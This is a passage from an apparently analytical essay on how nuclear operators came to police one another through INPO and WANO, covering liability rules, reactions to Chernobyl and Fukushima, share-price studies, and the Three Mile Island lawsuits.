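Devanney's account could still hold if executives had reason to fear a bill above the legal maximum. Under the 1975 law, Congress would review any accident whose damages exceeded the cap and take whatever action it thought necessary to protect the public, which might have included charging the industry more. Congress did raise the premium more than twelvefold, to $63 million, in 1988. At that level, the same 1 percent chance is worth $630,000 a year per reactor, enough to make joint inspections attractive, but the utilities had founded INPO nine years earlier.

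Cristian Trout uses the dates to argue the opposite in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The retrospective premium had existed since 1975, but the operators created no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. Trout emphasises that operators would owe the premium only after an accident, and doubts that a similar shared liability proposed for AI developers would be enough to make them cooperate.

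The timing counts against Devanney's claim, as he concedes with the word "belatedly". If the liability had been a sufficient motive, the utilities could have acted on it at any time in the previous three years. The accident did not show them how the premium worked, since nobody had to pay it. When they began to plan INPO in April and May of 1979, they had experienced the NRC's bulletins, the closure of the Babcock & Wilcox plants and a fall in their share prices. The hostage remark, as scholars quote it, does not mention insurance either.

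The same dates are weaker evidence for Trout's broader doubt about shared liability. An operator that ignored a possible charge of $5 million, for an accident it thought very unlikely, may have judged that inspections would cost more than they saved. We can infer little from its inaction about how it would have responded to a charge of $158 million. The period was also short, just over three years, and building an organisation like INPO takes time.

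The losses that Price-Anderson did not cover support Trout better. It had long been recognised that one accident could set back the whole industry, with losses far larger than $5 million per reactor, but this danger had not led the utilities to police one another either. Some executives may have thought a serious accident too improbable to plan for. Three Mile Island changed their estimates of both the probability and the cost, and a law that raises only the cost would not change their estimate of the probability.

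A legal liability can influence companies before an accident if they have to pay something for it by then. The retrospective premium costs an operator nothing in an ordinary year. But after Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion per site. Operators buy that cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company owned by its policyholders that requires INPO membership. A utility that left INPO would therefore have trouble meeting a condition of its licence straight away, even without an accident.

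## Accidents abroad and operators in other countries

The Price-Anderson Act charges American operators for one another's accidents, but not for accidents abroad. Chernobyl and Fukushima could hurt foreign operators only if their own governments, customers or investors reacted. Blandford and May write that what happens in one country usually affects the industry's future in others. But governments reacted very differently after each accident, with some giving up nuclear power and others continuing to build.

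### National reactions to Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. Italy reacted most strongly. In November 1987 Italians voted, by majorities of more than 70 percent, to repeal three legal provisions that helped the nuclear industry, including one that let the government overrule towns that refused a plant. None of the questions was about closing existing reactors, but politicians took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and by 1990 Italy had shut its last plants.

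After Chernobyl, Swiss voters approved a ten-year ban on new plants in 1990 but refused to phase out the existing ones. The Philippines mothballed a finished reactor in 1986 and Poland abandoned a half-built one in 1990, though both countries had just changed regimes, so the accident was probably only part of the reason. West Germany closed no plants at first, but the Social Democrats, then in opposition, resolved within months to give up nuclear power. They came to office in 1998, and their phase-out law took effect in 2002. France and Japan kept building reactors, and Britain approved a new one at Sizewell less than a year after the accident.

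How closely a country's reactors resembled Chernobyl's did not predict whether it would close them after the accident. Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that could surge in power as it lost cooling water and had no Western-style containment building. Italy closed its reactors even though they were of quite different types, while the Soviet Union, which owned every RBMK in the world, modified them and kept them running. The three surviving reactors at Chernobyl were back in service by the end of 1987, and the last ran until December 2000. Russia still operates several RBMKs.

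The need for electricity explains more. Soviet Armenia closed its only nuclear plant after an earthquake in 1988, and independent Armenia reopened one of the two reactors in 1995 because the country was desperately short of power. An American visitor learned that there were brownouts whenever that reactor stopped.

### The founding of WANO

Western operators therefore had good reason to fear another Soviet accident. Voters in their own countries might respond by closing their plants, but the operators had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors. Soviet operators, who ran the most worrying plants, had less to lose because they had much less to fear from voters.

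According to WANO's own history, Chernobyl ended operators' illusions that they could work solely within their own companies or countries. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002), the organisation's origins were described by Zack Pate, the American who had visited Armenia, who had run INPO and was then WANO's chairman. A little over a year after Chernobyl, top executives from 29 countries met in Paris, and nearly all of them agreed to create an international safety organisation. Its first chairman was Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, and his successor was a senior executive of Électricité de France (EDF), the French state utility.

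The operators signed WANO's charter in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Marshall told them, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. The newspaper said the group aimed to prevent accidents and improve the industry's public image. As with INPO, it is hard to tell how much each aim mattered.

Nearly every operator joined WANO, but it could demand very little of them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) listed its aims as faster exchange of information, a shared database and direct contact between plants' staff, but not inspection. WANO held its first peer review in 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary, as part of a trial of two reviews in each of its four regions. Pate said that members were slow to accept the idea. By 2000 WANO had reviewed 62 percent of the world's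 plants. The reviews were still voluntary in 2002, and WANO, unlike INPO, did not accredit members' training.

WANO's regional structure made agreement easier but left the central organisation weak. WANO had regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, each with its own governing board, and a small coordinating office in London. Every member of the Moscow centre ran Russian-designed plants. This helped with language and technical knowledge, but also meant the operators Western companies worried about most dealt mainly with one another.

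WANO's most effective early tool may have been its statistics. Members reported measures such as unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses, and could compare their plants with others. Pate said that managers in the bottom half worked hard to get out of it. On an index combining these measures, the lowest quarter of plants rose from 42.5 points in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001. WANO cannot take all the credit, because Western governments were also paying for safety improvements at Soviet-designed plants in those years. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mentioned that regulators in other countries suspected operators of manipulating such figures. Pate replied that WANO had found errors but no sign of deliberate misreporting.

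Governments could apply pressure that WANO could not. The European Union made Lithuania promise to close its two RBMK reactors as a condition of membership, and helped pay for dismantling them. The second closed at the end of 2009. Bulgaria and Slovakia had to close older Soviet-designed reactors on similar terms.

### Japan closes its fleet

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Tokyo Electric Power's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactor cores melted, and the government evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres. Japan's 54 reactors supplied just under 30 percent of its electricity at the time.

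Japan's other reactors closed gradually, without a single order. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident local governments would not agree to let them restart. In May 2011 the prime minister also asked Chubu Electric to close its Hamaoka plant, which stood near a dangerous fault, and the company did. The rest stayed shut after reaching their inspection dates, and by May 2012 none was running. Two reactors at Ohi then operated for a little over a year, after which Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

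American regulators closed the Babcock & Wilcox plants for a few months after Three Mile Island. After Fukushima, Japanese utilities that had no accident lost all their nuclear output for years and had to buy imported fuel to replace it.

Japan's other nuclear utilities had to help pay the victims of TEPCO's Fukushima accident. On 13 April 2011, news broke that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and ask other utilities to cover some of the compensation. Ferstl and colleagues found that shares in every Japanese nuclear utility except TEPCO fell significantly that day. A law passed in August made all the reactor operators contribute to a compensation fund, which nothing had obliged them to do when the accident happened. After Three Mile Island in 1979, American executives had reason to fear a similar charge for damages above the Price-Anderson limit.

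### Germany and the countries that carried on

In December 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years, postponing the phase-out that the Social Democrats had passed. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami hit Fukushima, it suspended the extension for three months and ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down. An eighth, already out of service, never reopened. On 30 May Merkel announced that all 17 reactors would close by 2022, and parliament agreed a month later.

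Switzerland dropped plans for three new reactors on the day of the German moratorium but let the existing ones run. Italy had been planning to build reactors again, but in June 2011 its voters rejected nuclear power for a second time.

After the Fukushima accident, France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, ordered safety checks but kept relying on nuclear power. President Nicolas Sarkozy offered to sell electricity to Germany. His successor, François Hollande, promised to reduce the nuclear share to half, but only one plant closed, in 2020. China stopped approving new reactors within a week of the accident and began again in October 2012. In the United States, the NRC reviewed all 104 reactors and reported in May 2011 that it had found no problem threatening their safety. In 2012 it ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power. American operators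 therefore bore some cost, though far less than German or Japanese ones.

### What the shares did

Ferstl and colleagues measured the effect on companies that operated at least 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. Their sample had nine companies in Japan, two in Germany, 17 in the United States and one, EDF, in France. They estimated expected returns with a three-factor model, which allows for the performance of the market, of small companies and of companies with low valuations. They tested the companies in each country jointly and allowed for how their shares tend to move together, which deals with the weakness of studying many utilities on a single date.

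Betzer, Doumet and Rinne (2011), in *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth*, followed energy companies in more European countries for 20 trading days, using the simpler market model. Some of the companies, including all the Austrian ones, had no reactors.

| Country | First five trading days (Ferstl and colleagues) | 20 trading days (Betzer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | −9.9% | Not studied |
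| Japan without TEPCO | −3.0% | Not studied |
| Germany | −6.4% | −3.5% |
| France | −6.3% | −5.6% |
| Switzerland | Not studied | −16.0% |
| Italy | Not studied | −0.9% |
| Austria | Not studied | +15.7% |
| United States | −3.2% (not significant) | No effect |

The two Japanese figures imply that TEPCO alone had an abnormal return of about −65 percent in the first week. The other eight companies lost a further 8.9 percent over the next four weeks, though this loss was not statistically significant. Their losses look small because investors expected them to lose far less nuclear output than they eventually did. When the study ended on 15 April 2011, many Japanese reactors were still running and nobody knew that the whole fleet would close.

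Austrian companies gained because they could sell electricity to Germany at higher prices. American utilities could hardly make this kind of diversion gain. EDF was also well placed to sell to Germany, but its shares fell, so investors evidently expected the accident to cost the company more than it would gain from exports.

American utilities lost value after Chernobyl but, surprisingly, did not clearly lose value after Fukushima. One likely reason is that companies building reactors lost the most value in 1986, and very few were building them in 2011. The 3.2 percent loss after Fukushima, which was not statistically significant, could also be a real loss that the test was too weak to confirm.

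### The accident and the German announcement

*The Financial Impact of the Fukushima Reactor Meltdown on the Stock Returns*, a master's thesis (Schug, 2018), estimates that shareholders in the three listed German operators, E.ON, RWE and EnBW, lost €6.94 billion. This widely repeated figure combines €4.76 billion lost between 11 and 15 March with €2.18 billion lost around Merkel's announcement on 30 May.

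Besides the effect of the accident, the first part includes the effect of the moratorium, which fell within the same three trading days, and some of the general fall in the stock market. For March, Schug compared each share's return with its own past average, without adjusting for the market's movement that day. By this method, RWE lost 7.67 percent, or €1.94 billion. Under the market model, which the thesis also reports, RWE lost only 3.51 percent, or about €0.9 billion. Schug preferred the first method for March because the tsunami had driven down the whole German market, but used the market model for May, so the €6.94 billion combines two kinds of estimate.

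The accident's effect on share prices is hard to separate from the moratorium's. German nuclear shares did not fall on Friday 11 March. Over the weekend an explosion wrecked a reactor building at Fukushima, and on Monday the shares dropped sharply. The government announced the moratorium at 4:05 that afternoon, with less than an hour and a half of trading left in Frankfurt. *How policy changes affect shareholder wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2013), the published version of the earlier study, concludes that the policy reduced energy companies' value and the disaster did not. Daily prices cannot show this, because Monday's return includes the market's response to both.

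EDF provides a rough check, because France announced no closures. Ferstl and colleagues found that EDF's shares had an abnormal return of −3.1 percent that Monday, compared with −4.7 percent for the two German companies. If the accident alone would have lowered the German shares as much as EDF's, the moratorium accounts for the remaining 1.6 percentage points, worth about €1 billion. But EDF relied more on nuclear power, so the accident might have hurt it more, and its investors may have feared that France would copy Germany. The gap also depends on the method. In Schug's market-model results, EDF fell by 4.58 percent that day, more than either E.ON or RWE. The moratorium's effect could therefore have been anything from very little to well over €1 billion.

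EDF lost almost 6 percent on 5 and 6 April, most likely because the French government announced plans to keep electricity prices low. The French loss over 20 days is therefore less convincing evidence that an accident can hurt companies without any change in nuclear policy.

The effect of the May announcement is easier to isolate. E.ON fell by 2.18 percent that day and RWE by 1.56 percent, but Schug found no significant effect on seven nuclear operators elsewhere in the European Union. Investors apparently regarded the phase-out as a German matter. The €2.18 billion probably understates its cost, because investors already expected something like it after two months of public debate. The estimate is also fragile, since it is no longer significant when the window is eight days instead of five.

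The German operators got some of the money back in 2021, when the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion in compensation after losing in the constitutional court. More than half went to the Swedish company Vattenfall, and the three listed companies received about €1 billion between them.

### Why WANO tightened its reviews

TEPCO belonged to WANO, but WANO had not prevented the Fukushima accident. In August 2011, WANO's managing director, George Felgate, asked a class of young nuclear professionals, "Did WANO fail?" According to *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), every station in the world had received a peer review by then, but 21 had missed the goal of one every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. About 30 reactors never reported any mishaps. Performance had stopped improving about five years earlier, and the gap between the best and worst plants had not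 closed.

WANO's members also failed to learn from one another. Blandford and May point out that a 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France was a warning of what happened at Fukushima. They found that operators more readily adopted lessons that made plants run better than lessons that required immediate spending on protection, such as flood defences, against a disaster that might never happen. WANO's reviews did little to correct this because they focused on how staff ran a plant, not on whether its design could survive a tsunami.

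Within three weeks of the accident, WANO's board set up a commission of 14 senior executives under Tom Mitchell of Ontario Power Generation. WANO's members unanimously approved the commission's proposals at a meeting in Shenzhen, China, in October 2011. According to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had exposed gaps in its work. WANO also expected a stronger organisation to help public confidence.

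WANO now reviews plants every four years, with a follow-up visit after two. The reviews cover emergency planning, severe accident management and used fuel storage. WANO also began to review companies' head offices, and from September 2014 it gave each plant a safety rating (WANO, 2015). It looks at design information but does not recommend design changes (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018), so a WANO team could criticise a plant's flood preparations but would not tell it to build a higher sea wall.

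According to WANO, compliance improved. Dalrymple, a trade journalist who interviewed its new leaders in 2013, reported that all reactors were now reporting events and that WANO's staff would grow from 170 to nearly 400 by the following year. WANO had carried out 81 reviews since 2011, or about 35 a year. That rate was enough to review the world's roughly 200 stations every six years, but a four-year cycle needs about 50 reviews a year. WANO later agreed to count reviews by INPO and its Japanese counterpart towards the total. By 2018 every member had also had a head-office review.

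Outsiders cannot check much of this, because WANO keeps its reviews and ratings confidential. Its president, Vladimir Asmolov of Russia, argued in 2012 that it should publish the reviews. The next chairman refused, arguing that people speak more freely in private.

It is also unclear what happens to a member that refuses to comply. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011), a post on an industry news blog, mentions sanctions, but WANO's 2015 list of its twelve reforms includes none. Membership remains voluntary, as Mitchell confirmed in *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development* (2019) after becoming WANO's chairman.

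An incident in South Korea shows that a unanimous vote guarantees little. In February 2012, less than four months after the Shenzhen meeting, a reactor at the Kori plant lost all its AC power for 12 minutes and its cooling for 19. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) reports that the station manager hid this from the regulator and the company's head office. An executive of the company had sat on the commission that wrote the reforms.

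### What decides whether an accident spreads

Domestic politics seems to have mattered most. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and a phase-out law had been in force there until three months before the accident. An election was also due on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, a state with several reactors, and the Greens won that election despite the moratorium. In France, the main parties had long supported nuclear power and the state owned most of EDF. The Chinese government did not have to face voters.

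Dependence on nuclear power makes closure more expensive, which helps to explain why France, Armenia and Ukraine still use it. Italy got less than 5 percent of its electricity from reactors in 1986 and could give them up easily. But Japan shut down all its reactors even though it depended on nuclear power more than the United States did. China got only about 2 percent of its electricity from reactors but kept building because it needed the new ones.

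Distrust of the regulator did great damage in Japan. The agency responsible for nuclear safety belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so its assurances persuaded few people after the accident. Japan did not replace it with an independent regulator until September 2012, and every reactor then had to pass new tests. The NRC had no such conflict, and few American politicians challenged its conclusion that the country's plants were safe. But trust cannot be the whole explanation, because France kept its reactors even though its officials were accused for decades of playing down the fallout from Chernobyl.

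Investors first reacted to Fukushima with little regard to reactor design, although design later mattered a great deal to utilities' prospects. Kawashima and Takeda (2012), in *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices*, found that shares in Japanese utilities with reactors fell more than shares in those without, but that owning the same type of reactor as Fukushima's made no difference. Fukushima had boiling water reactors. The first 12 reactors to restart under the new rules were all pressurised water reactors, the other main type, and no boiling water reactor restarted until late 2024.

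The evidence covers only two accidents and perhaps a dozen countries, and the explanations overlap, since a country that depends heavily on nuclear power is also likely to have politicians who support it. It still suggests that an operator's exposure to a foreign accident depends more on the country it operates in than on how closely its plants resemble the one that failed.

### How long the damage lasts

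By 2026 several governments had reversed their earlier decisions, or were trying to. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. That August the Swiss government proposed lifting the ban that voters had placed on new reactors after Fukushima. Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow nuclear power again, 38 years after the first referendum. France dropped its plan to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half and intends to build at least six large reactors. China, which had 13 reactors in 2011, now has more than 55.

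In Japan, TEPCO restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in January 2026, the company's first restart since the Fukushima accident. It was the 15th reactor to return to service of the 54 Japan had before the accident. Operators have permanently closed about 20 of the others, and the rest have yet to restart.

Germany delayed its final closures by a few months when Russia cut off gas supplies, but shut its last three reactors in April 2023 and has reopened none. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, under a policy that had gained support after Fukushima. Most of those who voted in a referendum that August wanted to restart it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

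The reversals were due in large part to climate targets, rising demand for electricity, and high gas prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so they are weak evidence that the public had forgiven the industry. They also came too late for many of the companies that had suffered, because a change of policy can allow new construction but can't bring back a reactor that its owner has already dismantled.

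## How utilities turned a common danger into pressure on one another

A utility could do little about how voters or regulators would react to an accident at another company's plant. It could try to prevent the accident, but only by influencing how the other company ran the plant. That required someone to find the fault, tell people whose opinion the plant's chief executive cared about, and get those people to act.

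In *Industry Self-Regulation*, Gunningham and Rees (1997) complain that economists have largely ignored this kind of control because they study individual behaviour and neglect groups. Among other things, they examine "industrial morality", which here means a shared sense of what a responsible operator owes the others. Their complaint applies to the arithmetic of the 50 companies, which showed that joint inspections could be worth paying for but did not explain why an executive would care when colleagues told him his plant was badly run.

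### What the executives asked for

Utility executives could use the hostage argument to justify criticising each other's plants, because problems at one plant affected them all. In most industries, a chief executive who criticised a competitor's factory would be told it was none of his concern. Lee's version, in which the weakest performer holds everyone else hostage, also implied that the weak performer was wronging the others.

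A utility executive who accepted the argument also had to take a close interest in his own reactors, since he could hardly answer to his peers for a plant he knew little about. Blandford and May, following Rees, put management involvement first among the lessons of the accident.

Utilities also had to lend good people. In 2010, INPO was carrying out about 33 inspections a year. If seven members of each team were working engineers and managers from other companies, the industry had to supply about 230 of them a year, or nearly nine per utility, in addition to those on longer loans.

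Asking utilities to pay for another company's accident was harder, and even in the industry best known for its shared fate, the trade association tried to make the request as painless as it could. In January 1983 the Edison Electric Institute asked its roughly 200 members to raise $150 million of the $192 million the industry had been asked to give towards the Three Mile Island cleanup. Each company received a target based on its electricity sales and nuclear capacity, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in Three Mile Island Alert's *Island Updates* (1983). The institute set no deadline and stressed that payment was voluntary. Its executive vice president, Frederick Webber, hoped that state commissions would let companies charge their customers, who would "barely see it". He expected that shareholders might resist if they had to pay instead.

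General Public Utilities also used the idea that all plants were in the same position to argue for restarting its undamaged reactor, Unit 1. The reactor was still closed, and an NRC appeal board doubted that the plant could reliably remove leftover heat from the core after a small leak. In a letter of 4 January 1983, the company replied that these questions were "not unique to TMI-1" and applied equally to similar plants already operating. It argued that the NRC could not consistently let those plants run while keeping Unit 1 shut. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the restart, answered that nobody had proved the other plants had equally serious deficiencies.

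If the commissioners had accepted the company's comparison but still thought Unit 1 unsafe, they would have had a reason to close other utilities' reactors. A weak operator could therefore defend itself by pointing out its resemblance to stronger ones. The stronger operators had reason to want its problems fixed, but also to hope that nobody examined those problems too closely.

### From a finding to a chief executive's embarrassment

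Engineers from other plants had an advantage over government inspectors, who depended heavily on what operators told them. Congress's auditors found that utilities, not the NRC, had first identified all 16 significant events the agency reported for 1993. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, cites this as evidence of a weak regulator. The finding also suggests why a visiting engineer who ran a similar reactor every day might notice things an outsider would miss.

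INPO's inspectors also looked beyond compliance with the rules. That called for judgement, and therefore for people whose judgement the plant's staff respected.

Blandford and May think INPO was extraordinarily effective because it worked with staff, middle managers and senior executives. A plant manager could ignore a critical report that only he received, but that was harder if his chief executive had heard the same criticism. In a 2013 document that the National Academies' *Lessons Learned* quotes, INPO wrote that responsibility for safety runs from the board of directors to the individual worker, with "no one in the organization" exempt.

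The grades then went to the other chief executives at their closed annual meeting, where they learned which of them was endangering the rest. INPO kept the grades from the public so that inspectors could criticise frankly and companies could respond without worrying how outsiders would read the criticism. Incidents and operating results remained public. This arrangement nearly meets the earlier condition that conduct be more visible to other companies than to everyone else.

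A bad grade probably mattered because the chief executive had different things at stake from the company. In the earlier example, a member that skipped the safety measure was $5 million better off, and its peers' disapproval would not cost it that much. But the chief executive did not get to keep the $5 million, and in a regulated utility much of it might eventually go to customers through lower rates. The embarrassment was all his, and he would meet the same people again the next year. If so, peer pressure could work even where it cost the company almost nothing. It would work badly on an executive who was about to retire, thought the grade was unfair, or didn't care what the others thought.

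### What made the pressure possible

The utilities had several advantages that would be hard to reproduce. One was that most were regional monopolies, so a company could show a visiting engineer its best methods without losing customers to his employer. That began to change in the 1990s, when governments opened parts of the electricity business to competition. Shirley Ann Jackson, then chair of the NRC, warned in 1996 that competition might push companies to cut spending until safety suffered. Competition could also have given them a reason to keep good methods to themselves.

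The reactors were similar enough for one company's engineers to judge another's work. This made criticism harder to dismiss, because a manager could not easily claim that an inspector who ran the same make of reactor did not understand the plant.

The group was also small. In 2010, 26 utilities ran reactors, and all their chief executives could have fit around one large table. There were more utilities in the 1980s, but still few enough for the executives to know one another and notice who was missing. An executive who ignored his colleagues could not go unnoticed, as the owner of one of several thousand small factories might.

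Finally, many of the people involved had learned about reactors in the Navy. Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's first president, had served under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the nuclear fleet. Rickover told Congress in 1974 that he was responsible for a ship "from the very beginning to the very end" of its life. Before 1979, utility executives had seldom thought about their reactors that way. Blandford and May see the Navy's influence in INPO's insistence that plants look for their own faults and show they have corrected them. Former Navy men on both sides of an inspection would already have agreed on much of what made a reactor well run.

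However, INPO could not adopt the Navy's chain of command. Rickover chose his officers, while INPO could only try to persuade a utility to replace a bad manager. When Congress asked Rickover after the accident why naval reactors had such a good record, he replied that it was a mistake to single out one element as the key, because each depended on all the others. The Navy's habits might therefore have achieved much less without its authority.

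### The lawsuit against Babcock & Wilcox

Fear of a shared loss could also lead utilities to keep quiet about a fault. The best-known example is General Public Utilities' lawsuit against Babcock & Wilcox over the utility's wrecked reactor.

General Public Utilities sued the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, in March 1980, at first for $500 million, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Legal History of Three Mile Island*. The claim had grown to $4 billion by the time the trial opened on 1 November 1982. The utility alleged that Babcock & Wilcox had failed to pass on what it knew about the valve that stuck at Davis-Besse 18 months before the accident. Babcock & Wilcox replied that the "overwhelming primary cause" was the utility's own negligence.

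In a separate suit, also for $4 billion, the utility claimed that the NRC should have warned it about Davis-Besse. Government lawyers answered that the agency owed the industry no such duty. A judge refused to dismiss the case in November 1982, but it eventually failed. In both suits the utility argued that someone else should have told it what another plant's operators already knew, and by then INPO had taken on the job of passing along such information.

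The trial against Babcock & Wilcox was bad for the industry whoever won, because other companies owned the same equipment and answered to the same regulator. If the utility was right, a major manufacturer had not told its customers about a known danger, and if the manufacturer was right, the NRC had licensed a utility that could not run a reactor. Lawyers for each side also had a strong incentive to make the other look as bad as possible.

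Much of the damage fell on General Public Utilities. In April 1983 The American Lawyer, a legal magazine, judged that the company came out of the trial looking as bad as or worse than the power company in *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear accident that had opened 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island. The passage, reprinted in Three Mile Island Alert's *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, describes staff who falsified leak records to keep the reactor running and an operations chief who had someone else take his licensing exam. Three Mile Island Alert is a campaign group critical of the company, but the courts later supported both charges. Metropolitan Edison, the subsidiary that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to one count over the leak records and no contest to six others, and a court convicted the operations chief in 1984.

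The two companies settled on 24 January 1983, after almost three months of trial. Babcock & Wilcox agreed to give the utility rebates of up to $37 million on goods and services it bought over the next ten years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983). Even the full amount was less than 1 percent of the claim, and the utility could collect it only by buying more from the company it had blamed for the accident.

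Cristian Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, attributes the settlement to pressure from other plant owners. The companies instead said in a joint statement, which the York Daily Record reported the next day, that neither had proved the other was the cause and that continuing would be too expensive. Their statement does not rule out Trout's account, because a company that had settled under pressure from its peers would be unlikely to announce it.

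But General Public Utilities had its own reasons to end the case. The testimony was humiliating, and three weeks earlier the company had asked the NRC to let it restart Unit 1, a decision that depended partly on whether the commissioners could trust its management. It also needed money from other utilities, and their trade association was asking members for contributions that month. This would have given the other owners some influence over the company, though there is no direct evidence that they used it. Pressure from them is plausible, but the case might well have ended without it.

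The settlement did not keep the evidence from the regulator, if that was its aim. The NRC's own papers show that it reviewed the trial record, although the campaign group's chronology records that it refused to do so in February 1983. The NRC's *Review of GPU v. B&W Trial Transcript* (1983) records that the commissioners called for reviews on 25 February and 25 March, partly to find anything that might affect the restart. In May the NRC's staff withdrew its support for the utility's management, largely because of the unresolved allegations about leak records, and did not restore it until July 1984.

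### Why hiding a fault can pay

The earlier example shows how tempting concealment can be. The 49 peers together stood to lose $1,960 million from an accident, so policing that cut its probability by one percentage point was worth $19.6 million to them. If the accident had already happened and a trial would add 1 percent to their losses, stopping the trial would save them the same amount without requiring any inspectors.

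Concealment saves that much only if the hidden information would not have prevented another accident. If operators elsewhere could have learned from it, hiding it exposes the peers to a repeat of the full $1,960 million loss. The peers may also end up worse off if the public discovers what they hid. Shared fate gives a far-sighted utility good reasons to spread bad news within the industry, but a utility worried about its next rate hearing may prefer to keep the news secret.

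INPO's secrecy at least allowed other operators to learn, but some utilities made agreements that kept information even from them. By 1996, nuclear utilities had brought at least 14 lawsuits against Westinghouse over its steam generators. Corrosion was damaging the generators' thin tubes, which keep radioactive water from the reactor separate from the water that drives the turbine. The NRC had found various kinds of tube damage at no fewer than 40 reactors. According to the Project on Government Oversight, many of the utilities settled and agreed with Westinghouse to seal important court documents, so other owners of the same equipment could not read them.

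Public Citizen's *Public Interest Groups Reach Settlement to Unseal Court Documents on Nuclear* (1996) announced that campaigners had won the release of papers alleging that Westinghouse had known its generators were prone to dangerous corrosion. Westinghouse had an interest in keeping the papers from its other customers, so the secrecy did not necessarily come from fear for the industry. But the utilities that agreed to it put their own settlements ahead of warning other utilities, which is not what a shared fate should lead them to do.

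The industry could also unite against the regulator. Ivan Selin, a former NRC chairman, complained that when the agency raised a problem with motor-operated valves, the industry denied the problem without investigating it. The NRC had to spend a lot of time and money proving it was right, and by then several years had passed without repairs. Besides the danger, the owners shared an equal interest in avoiding an expensive requirement that would apply to all of them.

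### Where peer pressure ran out

In INPO's early years, utilities often ignored its findings. Philadelphia Electric left serious problems at its Peach Bottom plant uncorrected until the NRC closed the plant in 1987. An executive could agree that every utility was in danger and still think his own plant was fine. He might also expect other utilities to tolerate him, since they had no power to close his reactor and would not want to draw public attention to it.

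The industry therefore came to rely on other pressures as well. The NRC could fine a utility or shut its plant. Insurers required INPO membership and used INPO's ratings to help set premiums. A utility that left INPO would also stop receiving its reports of mishaps at other plants and lose the accreditation of its own training programmes.

All of this still did not reach every plant. Davis-Besse, where operators had caught the stuck valve in time in 1977, shut down for refuelling in February 2002. During the shutdown, workers found a cavity the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Corrosion had eaten through about six inches of steel in places, leaving only a lining three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. There had been warning signs, and Blandford and May think the owner probably failed to act on them because it put production first. Prosecutors later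 charged two former employees and a contractor with hiding evidence from the NRC. Blandford and May blame the owner, the NRC and INPO, and note that the discovery had serious consequences for every other American utility with a pressurised water reactor.

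## Testing whether shared fate produces self-policing

Rees argues that shared losses led the utilities to police one another through INPO, and that this policing made their plants safer. The industry's good record since 1979 does not prove him right, because the utilities had other reasons to improve, nor does the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse refute him. Three other cases help test his explanation. Chemical companies faced a similar threat after 1984 and responded with a much weaker scheme. From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors began selling into competitive electricity markets. In 2026, a group of new reactor companies had to decide whether to work with INPO.

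### Who made American reactors safer

The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, which suggests that reactors became safer but could also be luck. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years when the accident happened, and have run for roughly 4,500 since. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed and exactly one such accident happened in those 4,900 reactor-years, the chance of it falling in the first 400 would be about 8 percent.

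Unplanned outages are a better measure because they are much more common. Most begin with a scram, an emergency shutdown that puts extreme stress on a plant's equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. A hazard model estimates the chance that a plant running today will stop unexpectedly tomorrow, given how long it has been running. In such a model fitted to American plants, that chance fell substantially after Three Mile Island. The fall followed safety improvements led by the NRC, so the regulator's work is an obvious possible cause.

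*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on the nuclear fleet in 1998. They found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when its purpose was safety and not efficiency. Utilities also had a strong financial reason to avoid scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns), since Jeff Place, an INPO vice president, puts the cost of recovering from even a simple one at about $10 million.

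These results do not really conflict, because INPO and the NRC oversaw the same plants in the same years. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and every plant needs an NRC licence. Isolating INPO's effect would require some plants that had only the NRC, and there are none.

INPO and the NRC also rely on each other. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, described INPO's reviews as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO has needed the NRC's power to close plants. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, reports that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC then inspected the plants itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

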